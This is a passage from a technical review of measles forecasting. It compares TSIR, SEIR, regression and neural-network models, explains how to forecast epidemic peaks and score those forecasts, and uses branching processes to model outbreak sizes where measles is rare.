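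These results show how much of the forecast's uncertainty comes from the reporting rate. Dong and Wakefield judged the forecasts by root mean squared error, not coverage, so the results do not show that the wider intervals are calibrated. The comparison also makes fixing the rate look better than it would be in practice, where a forecaster has to use an estimate. Intervals based on a wrong estimate would be too narrow and in the wrong place.

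The regression also tends to overestimate the reporting rate when records are short. In the simulation, which used 36 months of data for this step, the estimate was 10.7 percent when the true rate was 10 percent. As the record lengthens, the overestimate shrinks to zero and then becomes an underestimate, because the running total of cases is correlated with the error term. The random draws do not correct for this bias.

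Dong and Wakefield then applied the model to Benin, using monthly cases from 2012 to 2016 to forecast 2017 and 2018. They estimated that only 0.74 percent of infections were reported, with a seemingly precise 95 percent confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.81 percent. Their estimate of the share of the population susceptible at the start of 2012 was far less certain, at 2.8 percent with an interval from 0.5 to 14.9 percent. They estimated that the national campaign of 2014–2015 immunised 50 percent of susceptible people, with an interval from 15 to 86 percent. They correctly forecast the timing and relative size of the first two outbreaks but got both wrong for the third.

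The narrow interval for Benin's reporting rate depends on treating birth and vaccination figures as exact and the reporting rate as constant. Very low rates are not unusual in such estimates. The review *Bridging Traditional Modeling and Artificial Intelligence in Measles Epidemiology* describes a model of 79 zones in Ethiopia that estimated reporting at below 3 percent in every region. That model also fitted better with vaccine effectiveness substantially below the usual assumption of 93 percent. A forecaster who gets vaccine effectiveness wrong will misjudge both the number of susceptible people and the reporting rate derived from it.

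### SEIR forecasts for Chinese provinces

A susceptible-exposed-infectious-recovered (SEIR) model adds a group for people who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on. It usually works in continuous time, so it does not need a time step that matches the interval between cases. It can also use separate estimates for the lengths of the latent and infectious periods.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the influences of climate conditions on measles transmission in China*, fitted SEIR models to data from 27 provinces and province-level cities for 2005 to 2007, then forecast 2008. They used iterated filtering, which simulates many epidemics at once, keeps those closest to each new observation, and repeats the process to find the most likely parameters. The method also estimates how many people were susceptible at the end of 2007, and the forecast starts from that estimate.

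They compared three ways of making transmission vary over the year. One was a simple wave whose timing the model estimated from the cases. Another depended on humidity, and the last on humidity and temperature. In Shandong, where the 2008 outbreak differed in size from those of earlier years, the 95 percent prediction intervals covered the following shares of the observed counts:

| Seasonal driver | Coverage in Shandong, 2008 |
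|---|---|
| Wave with estimated timing | 100% |
| Humidity | 75% |
| Humidity and temperature | 67% |

With monthly counts, these shares would be 12, 9 and 8 months out of 12. One province in one year is very little evidence, especially since misses tend to cluster, but 67 percent is far enough below 95 to suggest that the third model's intervals were too narrow there. The simple wave also did best across all provinces on a combined ranking of five measures. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it could be fitted freely to the observed timing of past epidemics. The model with humidity and temperature did better in more of the northern provinces, where measles reliably peaked in spring.

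In the south, outbreaks were less regular. Guangdong's peak came between June and August in the years used for fitting but in May in 2008, which no model with a fixed seasonal pattern could have predicted. Wang and colleagues chose 2005 to 2008 because epidemics were still fairly regular then; they became more sporadic from 2009 onward.

The Chinese results also suggest that TSIR models miss some susceptible people, because they count only births as additions to the susceptible population. Migrant workers, many of them unvaccinated, made up 29.5 percent of Beijing's population. The models' estimates of susceptibility there averaged 12.3 percent, in line with blood surveys, although local children had high vaccination rates. Provinces with more incoming migrant workers had higher estimated susceptibility and more measles. In such places, a model that tracks only residents' births and vaccinations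 would start with too few susceptible people.

### TSIR against a regression on past cases

If the number of susceptible people matters so much, tracking it should improve forecasts. Lau and colleagues tested this by comparing TSIR, which tracks it, with LASSO regression, a machine-learning method that chooses among many possible predictors.

Their LASSO model predicts the logarithm of cases k steps ahead from average births and the logarithms of cases in each of the previous 130 two-week periods (five years). It has a separate set of coefficients for each horizon up to two years. With so many coefficients, ordinary regression would fit chance patterns. LASSO adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

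The TSIR and LASSO models were trained on pre-vaccination data from 1944 to 1951 and used to forecast measles in London up to 1964. LASSO used data from eight large English cities, including London, each with more than about 300,000 people, the size usually needed for measles to persist without being reintroduced. Both models followed the epidemics well at short horizons and lost accuracy from about 16 weeks ahead. They performed about equally well, although the TSIR forecasts were more volatile. TSIR was clearly better when LASSO had only London's data, so tracking the number of susceptible people in effect helped about as much as adding data from seven more cities.

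After vaccination, the useful forecast horizon was shorter. For London from 1985 to 1994, both models could predict the irregular outbreaks a few weeks ahead but predicted them poorly beyond 8 weeks.

The results were different for New York. Lau and colleagues trained LASSO on data from seven US cities from 1932 to 1940, then tested LASSO and TSIR on the years up to 1945. New York's epidemics were less regular than England's, and LASSO seemed to predict their size and direction better than TSIR did. Lau and colleagues found similar results for other large US cities but say only that LASSO "may" outperform TSIR. Their caution is justified because the test period contains few epidemics.

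How can a regression on past cases match a model that tracks susceptible people? The number susceptible today is past births minus past infections, so a long enough record of cases already contains most of the information. In the earlier version of the paper, Lau, Becker and colleagues, in *Comparing the predictive power of machine learning and semi-mechanistic models*, show the link by taking logarithms of the first TSIR equation:

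log Iₜ₊₁ = log βₜ₊₁ + α log Iₜ + log Sₜ

The latest cases have a positive coefficient, α, while earlier cases should have negative coefficients because they reduce S. The LASSO coefficients roughly matched this pattern, which was not built into the model. The coefficient for the latest period was slightly below 1, like α, and most of the others within the past year were negative. The coefficients for cases two and three years earlier were positive, probably because of the epidemic cycle.

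LASSO also predicted London's switch from yearly to two-yearly epidemics around 1950 after training only on data from 1944 to 1946, and it did about as well without birth data. It could do this because each forecast still used the preceding case counts, which already reflected the change in births. The regression would not have this advantage if a vaccination campaign had just removed many susceptible people, because past case counts would not reflect the campaign. A TSIR model can account for the campaign by subtracting the people immunised from the number susceptible.

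### Chaos and the case for semi-mechanistic models

The Lyapunov exponent, which measures the average rate at which small initial differences grow or shrink, explains the difference between London and New York. If it is negative, small errors shrink and epidemics return to the same cycle. If it is positive, the system is chaotic, and small errors grow exponentially, even without random events, until the forecast is no better than a guess.

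If errors in forecasting a chaotic epidemic double every three months, a 5 percent error in today's figures becomes 80 percent after a year. Halving the initial error to 2.5 percent would take much better surveillance but extend the useful horizon by only three months. Better data therefore help less and less, and even perfect equations would not remove the limit on how far ahead forecasts are useful.

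Lau and colleagues cite earlier work that found negative exponents for English measles before vaccination and positive ones for US cities. According to that work, a small difference in the seasonal pattern of transmission was enough to cause the chaos in the United States. But chaos cannot explain why forecasts for London also got worse from 16 weeks ahead. Errors in β and S limit how far ahead a model can forecast even when the underlying cycle is stable, and so does chance, especially in small outbreaks.

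In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether measles epidemics were chaotic. Tidd, Olsen and Schaffer had found that a chaotic SEIR model forecast better than linear time-series models, and they took this as evidence of chaos. Ellner, Bailey and colleagues (1996), in *Noise and Nonlinearity in Epidemics*, objected that the comparison left out the possibility that epidemics were nonlinear but also subject to substantial random disturbances.

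They tested it on monthly cases from five large cities before vaccination, fitting each model to the first half of the record and forecasting the second half. The test included the SEIR model, two flexible time-series models (one of them a neural network), and a type they called semi-mechanistic. This last type tracked the number of susceptible people as TSIR does, but used a neural network to learn from the data how new cases depended on susceptible people and past cases.

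All the nonlinear time-series models forecast better than the chaotic SEIR model, and the semi-mechanistic model was by far the most accurate. Ellner and colleagues attribute this to the models' assumptions. A complete SEIR model fixes the form of every relationship, including poorly understood ones such as how contact varies between age groups. A purely statistical model leaves out established facts, such as immunity after infection. The semi-mechanistic model includes those facts and estimates the relationships that are less well understood.

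The test favoured the winning semi-mechanistic model because that model treated the future number of people joining the susceptible group as known. Ellner and colleagues had estimated that number from case reports. A real forecaster knows recent births, which determine most of the new susceptible people for some months ahead, but does not have later case reports. The advantage is probably small for forecasts a month or two ahead and larger beyond that.

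The fitted model suggested that measles dynamics were close to the border between stability and chaos, and moved between the two depending on the state of the epidemic. If so, no single forecast horizon applies to measles. Cases in the same city could be predictable a year ahead in some years and only a few months ahead in others.

### Neural networks since 2024

In *Deep neural networks for endemic measles dynamics* (2024), Madden, Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger neural network and data from 1,452 towns and cities in England and Wales from 1944 to 1965. For each place, the network used past cases from that place, the ten nearest places and the seven largest cities, while TSIR used only that place's own cases and births.

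TSIR matched the network only in large cities and only two to four weeks ahead. In smaller towns, the network was better even at two weeks. Beyond eight weeks, the network was better in most places, by the widest margin in large cities.

The extra data explain at least part of this. Measles died out regularly in small towns and returned from elsewhere, so cases in a nearby city helped predict outbreaks, but TSIR did not use them. Madden and colleagues found that the network relied more on data from large cities when forecasting for smaller towns, which fits this explanation. A fairer test of the neural network itself would use a TSIR model with links between towns, but such models are hard to fit.

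The training data also affected the network's accuracy. When trained only on data from before 1948, the network predicted the later change to two-yearly epidemics up to eight weeks ahead but forecast their size poorly at longer horizons.

Madden and colleagues also combined the two approaches in a physics-informed neural network. While such a network learns to match the observed cases, it incurs a penalty whenever its output violates a set of equations, here those for susceptible, infected and recovered people. They trained one version with the susceptible numbers reconstructed by TSIR and another with only loose limits on them, and forecast London's measles two years ahead:

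| Version | Average absolute error, cases | Correlation with observed cases | Estimated infections per case in a fully susceptible population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose limits on susceptible people | 531 | 0.84 | 5.7 |
| TSIR reconstruction | 380 | 0.88 | 26.8 |

The reconstruction reduced the error by 29 percent. The estimate of 5.7 infections per case is far too low for measles. The other estimate, 26.8, is above the usual range of 12 to 18, though Madden and colleagues consider it broadly consistent with earlier work on the same data. The correlation of 0.84 shows that a network can produce a passable forecast even when its biology is badly wrong, but such a model would be unsafe for estimating the effect of a vaccination campaign.

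These comparisons, like those of Lau and colleagues, score point forecasts, so they do not show whether either kind of model gives calibrated prediction intervals. They also cover a period when measles was always present in large cities. A network trained on data from that period would learn little about outbreaks in a mostly vaccinated population.

*Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) addresses the difficulty of estimating so many unknowns from one city's cases. It uses a TSIR-style simulator for 40 British cities. From part of each city's record, it infers the contact rate, the reporting rate, the initial share of susceptible people and several other quantities, then estimates the later course of measles in that city. The method needs only simulated epidemics, not the exact probability of the observed cases, which would require adding up every possible course of the hidden infections.

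### Language models as forecasters and as modellers

General-purpose language models can also produce forecasts from a list of past counts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave 29 of these models measles data from 1,339 seasons in US states and territories between 1928 and 1962. Each model received 12 weeks of rising, unlabeled counts and forecast five percentiles for later weeks.

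For forecasts two weeks ahead, models with higher scores on general AI benchmarks did better. The rank correlation between benchmark score and forecast quality, measured by the continuous ranked probability score, was 0.64. At 16 weeks, the correlation was −0.42, so models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse. They detected the exponential growth and extrapolated it further, so their 90th percentiles were far too high for seasons that peaked early or stayed small.

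Tracking susceptible people should prevent this mistake, since growth in a TSIR model slows as the number of susceptible people falls. But Merrill and colleagues did not include a TSIR model, so the size of any advantage is unknown. Telling the models that the numbers described a communicable disease weakened the pattern. In a subset of 23 models, the correlation at 20 weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08. The models also ran with minimal reasoning, and the test predates the strongest models now available.

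An AI agent can instead use tested software to run an epidemic model. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani, 2026) tested this approach with Epydemix, an open-source package for simulating epidemics. One task was to set up an SEIR model of measles in Vermont and project outbreaks at vaccination coverage between 80 and 95 percent. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 did this task five times with the package alone and five times with an added interface that lists the available models and checks the settings before a run.

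With the interface, the agent's median number of turns fell from 45 to 36, and it generated 29 percent less text. Median total time fell from 644 to 519 seconds and median cost from $1.56 to $1.37, but both differences could be due to chance. These figures measure effort, not the accuracy of the projections. Gozzi and colleagues say the field still needs shared tests of correctness. For measles, such a test should check the starting number of susceptible people, because a simulation can run without errors even when that number is wrong.

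## Forecasting the size and timing of the peak

Peak size is the highest weekly count in a season or outbreak, and peak timing is the week when it occurs. Planners often ask for both, because a hospital that copes with an average week may still run out of isolation rooms in the worst one. A forecaster cannot read either off a chart of weekly forecasts, because the chart shows each week separately and a peak depends on how the weeks of one epidemic compare with each other.

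### Why the average curve hides the peak

Suppose a model gives three equally likely paths for the next three weeks:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Peak size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 100 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Path B | 20 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Path C | 40 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of the paths | 53 | 53 | 53 | 100 |

Every path peaks at 100 cases, but the average curve is flat at 53 because the paths peak in different weeks. The average curve therefore shows no peak, even though the peak's size is certain and only its timing is unknown. The highest point of an average curve can never exceed the average of the paths' peaks, and it is lower unless all the paths peak in the same week.

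Adding a prediction interval for each week does not solve the problem, because weekly intervals leave out how the weeks are correlated. In the table, each week has an equal chance of 20, 40 or 100 cases. The same is true of three equally likely flat paths, with 20 cases every week, 40 every week and 100 every week. The weekly averages and intervals stay the same, but the chance of a peak of 100 becomes one in three. If the weeks were independent, it would be 70 percent, again with the same weekly averages and intervals.

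Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, use an imaginary island of one million people to show how summarizing simulations week by week can underestimate the peak. The island's epidemiologists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive, so their simulated epidemics differ only in their starting date. Based on the weekly summary, the islanders prepare for 2,000 to 3,000 infected people at the peak, but every simulation peaks at more than 4,000.

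The problem also arose in real forecasts. Juul and colleagues examined simulations of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions in Denmark from May to October 2020. If peaks were like any other points on the curves, about 25 percent of them would lie above the 75th percentile for their day. Instead, 67 percent did in the worst-case scenario, 54 percent in the moderate scenario and 38 percent in the best-case scenario.

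### From simulated paths to a peak forecast

To forecast the peak, the forecaster summarises the paths only after finding the peak of each one:

1. Draw one complete path of weekly counts from the model.
2. Record its highest count and the week in which that count occurs.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Summarise the recorded peaks. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the sizes form a 95 percent prediction interval, and the share of paths that peak in each week is the probability of that week.

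Each path must include chance variation in the counts as well as the expected curve. If 500 cases are expected in each of four consecutive weeks and the dispersion parameter r is 6, the highest of the four counts averages about 720. A forecaster who used only the expected curve would predict a peak of 500.

The forecaster also has to define the period. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* defines peak incidence as the maximum within a stated season. If part of the season is over, the peak of each path is the larger of the highest count so far and the highest count still to come. Late reports complicate this because a peak may not show up in the counts until after it has passed, as happened in South Carolina.

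Juul and colleagues suggest a chart that scores each path as a whole. The software repeatedly picks a few paths at random and gives a point to every path that always stays between the lowest and highest of them. The chart shades the area covered by the half of the paths with the most points. Forecasters can also rank the paths by peak size, treating those with a typical peak as the most central.

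### Peak forecasts for Texas

Kowal used this procedure with the curve model, in which each year's epidemic is a mixture of a few seasonal shapes. The table gives the results for 95 percent intervals, from forecasts made after the first nine weeks of each year:

| Model | Peak size: median width, coverage | Peak timing: median width, coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial curves | 2,535 cases, 97% | 11 weeks, 94% |
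| Poisson curves | 1,504 cases, 84% | 10 weeks, 100% |
| Normal curves | 2,717 cases, 68% | 39 weeks, 90% |

The percentages are consistent with 31 forecasts, one for each year from 1950 to 1980. If so, the negative binomial model's intervals missed the peak size once and the peak timing twice. This is a good record, but 31 years is a short test. Even if the intervals' true coverage were only 90 percent, they would miss the peak size at most once in 31 independent years about 17 percent of the time. The evidence against the other two models' intervals for peak size is stronger. The Poisson intervals missed five times, and calibrated intervals would miss at least five times only about 2 percent of the time. The normal intervals missed ten times.

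For peak timing, the Poisson curves did at least as well as the negative binomial ones. Their intervals were slightly narrower and always contained the actual peak. Overdispersion probably matters less for timing because it mainly affects how high a single week's count can go, not the season in which an epidemic peaks.

If the results do combine all 31 years, the median interval width of 2,535 cases doesn't describe either the pre-vaccine or the post-vaccine period well. Intervals were much wider before the vaccine, and the two periods are similar in length (14 and 17 years), so the median falls near the boundary between the wide intervals and the narrow ones. It is probably too small for a typical epidemic year in the 1950s and too large for a quiet year in the 1970s.

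An 11-week window may add little for a planner, because a list of past peaks might have given a similar one without any model. Before the vaccine, cases in Texas usually peaked between weeks 10 and 20. Kowal did not test a baseline of past peaks. Kowal also compared peak forecasts only among the three curve models because the other methods do not readily supply them, although an analyst could have obtained them by simulating paths from SARIMA or the count regressions.

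If the prediction interval for the peak runs from mid-March to the end of May, a hospital can plan for extra staff in spring rather than summer. But a hospital that can afford extra nurses for only four weeks can't choose those weeks from the interval alone. The probability of a peak in each week would be more useful, since half of the total probability might fall within three or four weeks.

Prediction intervals can also have high coverage but give little information about when the peak will occur. In Kowal's artificial data, with 20 time points left to forecast, the negative binomial model's intervals for peak timing covered the true value every time, but their median width was 16 time points, most of the period in which the peak could occur.

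### July or December 1961

In a second forecast for 1961, Kowal used data from the first 25 weeks, up to late June, when the spring epidemic was already declining. Kowal defines the peak in this test as the highest count in the remaining weeks. The model gave a high probability to both July and December. The peak would fall in July if the end of the spring epidemic was larger than the start of the next one, and in December if it was smaller.

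A single interval is a poor description of a forecast with two likely peak times. Suppose the peak has a 55 percent probability of falling in early July, a 40 percent probability of falling in mid-December and a 5 percent probability of falling between them. A 95 percent interval then runs from July to December and includes an autumn in which a peak is very unlikely. The average peak date is in mid-September. The median is in July, but it would move to December if 15 percentage points of probability moved from July to December.

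A better summary starts with the most probable week and adds the next most probable until their combined probability reaches the required total. The resulting set of weeks can have gaps, as Kowal's 80 percent region for 1961 does. A histogram of the weekly probabilities is even simpler.

The split also depends on how the peak is defined. For a peak over the whole of 1961, the model would have compared each path with the spring counts already observed. Most of the distribution for the remaining peak was below 1,000 cases, so a spring count well above that would have been the year's peak in most paths. Defining the season as September to August would also have kept December's cases in the same season as the rest of their epidemic.

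### Forecasting a turning point during growth

The Texas forecasts could draw on records from decades of epidemics that usually rose and fell at the same time of year. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, argue that without such records nobody can forecast precisely when a growing epidemic will start to decline.

A model of infection and lockdown, fitted to Spain's active COVID-19 cases from 1 to 29 March 2020, matched the data well. Growth was already slowing by then, but the 95 percent prediction interval for the following weeks included both a levelling-off and renewed exponential growth. The lockdown was strict enough to produce a peak in only 26 percent of the fitted versions of the model, and in the rest it only slowed the epidemic. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the outcome does not show whether 26 percent was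 a reasonable probability.

Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with artificial data that had no errors or gaps. The possible futures still diverged quickly, so better data alone would not be enough.

A similar difficulty arises with measles when the number of susceptible people is unknown. Suppose a town has 2,000 susceptible people and a city has 20,000, and in both places each case initially infects two others. Both outbreaks start with the same number of cases and grow at the same rate at first, so forecasters cannot tell them apart from early counts. If people mix evenly and nobody intervenes, about 1,600 people will eventually catch measles in the town and 16,000 in the city. The city's peak will be ten times as high and come about 40 days later.

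Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, measured how quickly uncertainty about an outbreak shrinks as daily data arrive. They simulated epidemics with a susceptible-infectious-recovered model and calculated how much more probable the true values of the growth rate, peak size, peak timing and final size became. After five days, the true growth rate was more than 25 times as probable as it had been at the start. The true peak size and timing were over 20 times as probable by the time the outbreak peaked, but the final size was still poorly known.

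These results only partly answer Castro and colleagues, because a forecast that becomes good at the peak comes too late for many decisions. The test conditions were also favorable, with little noise and a known number of initial infections. Slow-growing and less severe outbreaks were harder to learn about, which is discouraging because most US measles outbreaks are small.

Knowledge from outside the case counts can help more. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, which studies Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of the final size settled only when the data extended slightly past the turning point. Because mosquito numbers there fall sharply from May, the epidemic would probably turn before then. When the researchers fixed the turning point at a date close to the true one, their estimates of the final size approached the one based on the full data. School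 holidays could similarly help estimate the turning point of a measles epidemic, but only where measles spreads mainly through schools.

Castro and colleagues conclude that forecasters can confidently give only the probabilities of different outcomes. Their argument counts against naming a single peak week while an outbreak is growing, but it is consistent with a probabilistic forecast such as an 11-week window for the peak.

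### Choosing what to forecast

The same simulated paths can supply forecasts of several other quantities, or targets:

| Target | What to record from each path | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Peak size and timing | Highest weekly count and its week | Seasonal measles |
| Total cases | Sum of the weekly counts | Seasonal measles and isolated outbreaks |
| Outbreak duration | Time until the outbreak meets the definition of its end | Isolated outbreaks |
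| Chance of exceeding a threshold | Whether the count passes the threshold | Isolated outbreaks, and seasonal measles where capacity is limited |

Forecasting a peak makes sense where measles is seasonal, because each year has one main epidemic and earlier years are a guide to it. A peak means little in an outbreak of six people with weekly counts of 2, 1, 2 and 1, where the highest count is only two cases and occurs in two different weeks. A national peak can also arise just because unrelated outbreaks happen to coincide. In early December 2026, US cases were still rising, so the highest weekly count of the calendar year might turn out to be in its last week, before any decline.

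**Total cases** are meaningful for outbreaks of any shape. The average total is the sum of the weekly averages, but a prediction interval for the total again requires whole paths. For example, paths A, B and C each have 160 cases, while the three flat paths have 60, 120 and 300, which also average 160.

The total size of an outbreak is hard to forecast early. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) tested how much data is needed to estimate the parameters of several epidemic models precisely. In a model where growth levels off, the growth rate became reasonably certain before the peak, but estimating the final size generally required data from near the peak or later.

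In the winter of 2025–2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the peak size and timing of hospital admissions for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, but the annual total of US measles cases. Its *Respiratory Outlook Update December 2025* (2025) gave a median of 1,396 measles cases for 2026, with a 50 percent interval from 696 to 2,644. By 27 February, the median had risen above 5,000 and the interval ran from about 3,100 to more than 5,000, according to its *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2026).

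The February median was on the correct side of 5,000, but the forecasters expected transmission to decline during the summer, and most cases came after early August. Even a correct total does not help a hospital decide when to prepare. The open-ended top category also limited the forecast, because "more than 5,000" could mean 5,500 cases or 50,000.

An outbreak's **duration** determines how long a health department must keep investigators on it, but depends on how the end is defined. In 2025, Texas declared its outbreak over after 42 days without a new case. *Mathematical modelling to inform outbreak response vaccination* (2024) notes that some researchers instead define an outbreak as the period when the effective reproduction number is above 1, which would end it around the peak. It also cites Brady and colleagues, who tried about 102 outbreak definitions on dengue data from Brazil and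 concluded that inconsistent definitions can hinder the response.

The chance of exceeding a threshold is often the most useful thing to forecast for an isolated outbreak, because most introductions of the virus lead to few cases and a small share lead to hundreds. If 900 of 1,000 simulated outbreaks stay below ten cases and 30 exceed 200, the median is below ten, and a planner given only the median would not learn of the 3 percent chance of more than 200 cases.

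The probability of exceeding a weekly threshold depends on whether it refers to a particular week or any week. In the example of paths A, B and C, the chance of more than 90 cases is one in three for each week, but 100 percent for at least one of the three weeks. The second figure is the chance that the peak exceeds 90, so it comes directly from the distribution of peak size. Juul and colleagues also assess long periods of pressure by counting the paths that stay above a threshold for a given number of days. In one Danish scenario, the chance of at least 200 new patients on any day was below 50 percent, and the chance of at least 400 a day for 40 consecutive days was below 1 percent.

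### How influenza challenges scored peaks

Influenza forecasters have far more experience publicly predicting peaks than measles forecasters do. CDC held its first influenza challenge in the winter of 2013–2014 and measured the season by the percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness. According to *Results from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge*, only one of the 13 forecasts due on 2 December predicted the timing of the peak to within a week, and three predicted its size to within one percentage point. By 19 December, two forecasts had the timing right to within a week.

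In *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, forecasts were most skilful for peak size and for the next few weeks, but generally poor for the peak week. In a later comparison by Reich and colleagues, quoted by UMass Amherst, over half of the models consistently beat a historical baseline, including on the timing and size of the peak.

Peaks are harder to forecast for new diseases because there are no earlier seasons to learn from. A US defence agency ran a contest to forecast chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease then spreading through the Americas. Peaks ranged from about week 8 in Saint Barthélemy to week 55 in Guyana. *Summary results of the 2014-2015 DARPA Chikungunya challenge* reports that only some participants predicted the exact peak week, and only in a few countries. The timing of recent measles outbreaks is similarly hard to predict.

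For several seasons, the influenza organisers also gave credit for probability placed within one week of the true peak. They added the probabilities given to the correct week and the weeks on either side, then took the logarithm. If two weeks tied for the peak, both counted as correct. With equal peaks in weeks 3 and 5, for example, they added the probabilities for weeks 2 to 6 (*Multiscale Influenza Forecasting*, 2019).

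Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*, showed that this score, which gives credit for near misses, rewards false certainty. Suppose a forecaster believes that weeks 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely. Reporting those probabilities gives an expected score of −0.27. If the forecaster claims to be certain of week 4, the score is zero, the best possible, for any of the three weeks, because each is within a week of the forecast.

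The score can even reward a forecaster for favoring a week they consider less likely. In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster believes there is a 60 percent chance that the peak will come in week 2 and a 40 percent chance that it will come in weeks 3 to 6. The best strategy is to put about 91 percent on week 3, because probability placed there earns credit if the peak comes in week 2, 3 or 4. Bracher altered real forecasts from the 2016–2017 season in the same way. The average score for the peak week improved from −0.48 to −0.43, although the altered forecasts no longer reflected the original model. Bracher doubts that any team did this deliberately, but a team that tunes its model to the score could do it by accident.

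Reich and colleagues published a reply on how useful different scores are for public health. Starting with the 2019–2020 season, the challenge gave credit only for the exact category, according to *Aggregating forecasts of multiple respiratory pathogens supports more accurate forecasting of influenza-like illness*. This rule removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it scores a forecast one week off the same as one ten weeks off.

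The ranked probability score, for which lower is better, avoids both problems. Applied to weeks instead of counts, it averages 0.44 for the honest forecast of weeks 3, 4 and 5 and 0.67 for the falsely certain one. It still gives a better score to a forecast that is one week off than to one ten weeks off. It also works for a forecast with two separate peaks, like Kowal's for late 1961.

### One peak per season

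Each place has only one peak per season against which to test forecasts, whereas weekly forecasts can be tested against a new count every week. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S* describes a typical influenza season with 33 weekly rounds of forecasts. Because all 33 rounds target the same peak, they are not independent tests. The later forecasts are also much easier, since a forecaster can often recognise the peak once several weeks of lower counts have followed. An average over the whole season can therefore make a method look better at predicting peaks than it is. Scoring forecasts made on the same calendar date each year separately, as in Kowal's test after week 9, avoids this problem.

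If 95 percent intervals really cover only 90 percent of peaks, a standard one-sided test needs about 150 independent seasons to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the shortfall, which is more seasons than any single state has.

Combining records from different places could allow a much larger test of peak forecasts. Merrill and colleagues assembled 1,339 state and territory seasons of measles to test language models, and similar records could be used here. Neighbouring states often shared epidemics, so the records contain fewer than 1,339 independent peaks. The records also end in 1962, before vaccination made outbreaks irregular.

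## Forecasting irregular outbreaks where measles is rare

This month's measles cases are a good guide to next month's where the virus circulates all the time, but where measles is rare there may be no current cases. The next outbreak then starts when somebody brings the virus in from elsewhere, so a forecast depends on how often that happens and how far the virus spreads each time.

### Outbreak size as a branching process

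A branching process is a model in which each case infects a random number of other people, independently of the other cases. If an imported case infects R others on average, they infect R² people in the next generation, then R³, and so on. When R is below 1, the average outbreak, including the imported case, has

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

cases. That is 5 cases at R = 0.8 and 20 at R = 0.95.

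Most outbreaks are far smaller than the average. Blumberg, Worden and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak*, draw the number of people each case infects from a negative binomial distribution. They use a dispersion parameter, k, of 0.27, which comes from US outbreaks between 2001 and 2011. A value this low means that most cases infect nobody and a few infect many people. With k at 0.27, the model gives these outbreak sizes:

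| R | Average size | Only one case | 10 or more cases | 100 or more cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 2.1 | 75% | 3% | 0.002% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 69% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 67% | 11% | 2.7% |

The first row uses the estimate of R for 2001 to 2011. At R = 0.95, two-thirds of outbreaks end with the first patient, but the few outbreaks with 100 or more cases account for about 80 percent of all cases.

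Raising R from 0.8 to 0.95 barely changes the size of a typical outbreak but quadruples the average size. A small loss of immunity can raise R by that much. If each case would infect 15 people in a fully susceptible population, the susceptible share only has to grow from 5.3 to 6.3 percent.

Health departments can estimate R from the share of cases that are imported. If each outbreak has one imported case and averages 1/(1 − R) cases in all, that share is 1 − R. In *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran*, 21 percent of cases from 2014 to 2016 were imported, which gives an R of 0.79 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.97. That interval corresponds to an average outbreak size of 3 to 33 cases.

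The method fails when outbreaks last many months. CIDRAP reported that only three of the first 588 US cases of 2026 were travel-related, which would put R at 0.995 and the average outbreak at about 200 cases. But most of the 588 belonged to outbreaks that had begun in 2025, so the cases that started them were in the 2025 count.

### Why annual totals are hard to forecast

Suppose the virus enters a country 60 times a year, as Blumberg and colleagues assume for the United States. At R = 0.8, the annual total averages 300 cases with a standard deviation of about 150. At R = 0.95, it averages 1,200 with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and about one year in five would have no outbreak of 100 cases or more, even if the population did not change. A forecaster who does not know whether R is 0.8 or 0.95 has to allow for both ranges of totals.

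The chance of a very large outbreak is even less certain. An outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in December 2014 caused 147 US cases. Blumberg and colleagues calculated that an outbreak at least that large should occur once every 14,200 years if R is 0.52 and k is 0.27. They calculated that it should occur once every 140 years if R is 0.60 and k is 0.18, which are both within the 95 percent confidence intervals.

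They also estimated R at 0.69, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.04, using cases after the exposure at the park, where 40 Californians caught measles and from which another 91 cases followed in the state. They left out the spread inside the park because including an outbreak chosen for its size would make the estimate too high. If R is 0.69 and k stays at 0.27, the same formula gives an outbreak of 147 or more cases about every 35 years.

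The quiet years from 2001 to 2011 provided little information about large outbreaks. Estimates from those years imply that outbreaks of three or more cases (CDC's definition) would average seven or eight cases. *Risk and Spatial Spread of a Measles Outbreak in Texas* cites CDC figures of 158 outbreaks and more than 3,000 cases from 2001 to 2019, or about 19 cases per outbreak.

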